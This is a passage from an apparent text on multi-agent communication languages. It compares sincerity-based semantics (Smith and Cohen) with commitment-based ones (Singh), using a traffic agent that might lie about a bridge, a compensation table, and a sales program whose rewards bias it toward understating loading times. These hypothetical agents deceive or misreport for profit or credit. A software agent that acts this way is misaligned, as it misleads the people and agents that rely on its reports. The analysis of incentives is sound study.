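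Suppose the traffic agent has recorded the bridge as closed but says it is open. When the delivery agent challenges this, the traffic agent replies that the sensor on the east pier reads "open". It has now made two false statements, and anyone with access to the sensor can check the second. A demand for reasons works best when the reasons are easier to check than the original claim, and it achieves little if the traffic agent replies only that a trusted colleague said so.

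If the traffic agent lies, it also has to remember what it told each receiver, because two delivery agents may compare its answers and a later truth may contradict an earlier lie. But Sklar and colleagues point out that constructing a case for a lie is generally no harder computationally than finding one for a truth, and may sometimes be easier. A delivery agent therefore can't treat a quick and coherent answer as a sign of honesty.

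### Errors and lies under a commitment

Defining messages by commitments overcomes the main practical weakness of FIPA's standard. An observer needs only the messages and the state of the bridge to decide whether the traffic agent kept its commitment, so the agent's owner can keep its program secret. A contract can also attach compensation to a violation, which settles who pays for a van's lost hour.

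The drawback is that Theorem 1, which lets a receiver infer the sender's belief from an assertion, no longer holds. The delivery agent can conclude from a commitment only that the traffic agent will be in breach if the bridge is closed. An agent may accept that risk without any belief about the bridge, just as an insurer can promise to pay for a fire without an opinion on whether one will happen.

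An honest mistake about the bridge breaches the commitment just as a lie does. This seems unfair to a careful sender, but the right level of compensation can still separate liars from honest agents. Suppose the traffic agent's owner earns €3 for each van that goes to the bridge, and delivery agents follow the traffic agent's messages. The sensor is right 90% of the time, and the bridge is open on half of all mornings. If the traffic agent says "open" when it believes the bridge is open, its owner has a 10% chance of having to pay compensation. If it says "open" when it believes the bridge is closed, the chance is 90%.

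| Compensation | Expected cost of an honest "open" | Expected cost of a lie | What a profit-seeking agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | €0.20 | €1.80 | always says "open" |
| €20 | €2 | €18 | says "open" only when it believes it |
| €50 | €5 | €45 | never says "open" |

Any amount between about €3.33 and €30 makes honesty the most profitable policy. A delivery agent that knows these figures can again infer from "open" that the traffic agent believes it. The inference now depends on evidence about the sender's incentives, so it fails if the sender has an undisclosed interest. For example, a rival that gains €500 by delaying a van of medicine would still profit from lying after paying €20.

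The last row shows the danger of demanding too much compensation. If compensation covers a loss of €50, an honest agent with this sensor says nothing, and vans lose a source that is right nine times in ten. However, the compensation also gives the owner a reason to improve the sensor. If the sensor were right 95% of the time, an honest "open" would cost €2.50 on average and be worth sending again. The sincerity axiom provides no such incentive, so treating errors like lies is partly an advantage, at least where the sender controls its own accuracy.

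A sender that can't improve its sensor can make a weaker commitment. If it says "my sensor reads open", it is in breach only if the sensor reads something else, which a log of the readings would show. The risk that the sensor is wrong then falls on the delivery agent, which can decide whether to accept it.

### The case for mental states in teams

Smith and Cohen designed their language for teams, so a defender can reply that Singh's objection concerns a different kind of system. Two programs that work for the same firm, and succeed or fail together, have nothing to gain by misleading each other. In the cheap-talk model, an unbiased sender can report the exact delay and the receiver can believe it. Even then, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so common interests alone do not guarantee communication. The agents must also expect messages to mean what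 they appear to mean, and a shared definition that requires sincerity can create that expectation.

Commitments are also less useful to a team than to a market. Compensation only moves money between the firm's accounts and does not undo the van's delay. After a false report, the delivery agent needs to know why the report was false, and a violated commitment does not show whether the cause was a broken sensor or a lie. If the delivery agent can assume that the traffic agent was sincere, it can infer that the traffic agent has a false belief, perhaps because of a broken sensor, and correct that belief before the next van sets out.

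Some useful messages also depend on what agents think. Fornara and colleagues had to leave *confirm* and *disconfirm* out of their library because a sender uses them when it believes the receiver is unsure or mistaken. Likewise, a traffic agent that has agreed to keep a barrier raised is in violation if the motor jams. A designer would have to add a separate rule requiring it to warn the delivery agent, whereas Smith and Cohen's joint commitments already include that duty.

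Singh is not persuaded by the appeal to teams. He regards joint intentions as an attempt to simulate a social relationship with mental concepts, and argues that agents cannot achieve the necessary mutual beliefs over an unreliable network. He accepts that beliefs and intentions may be suitable for specifying how an individual agent works. On this view, a firm could use them to design its own traffic agent and still deal with other firms through commitments.

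This division of labour seems sensible, but a firm's boundary is only a rough guide to where interests coincide. Suppose a company's sales program gets credit for every order it accepts, and its delivery program gets credit for every van that arrives on time. The sales program benefits from understating how long an order will take to load, so it is biased in Crawford and Sobel's sense even though both programs have the same owner. A designer who wants to assume sincerity within a team therefore has to check what each program gets credit for, and may be able to remove the bias by rewarding both programs for the same result.
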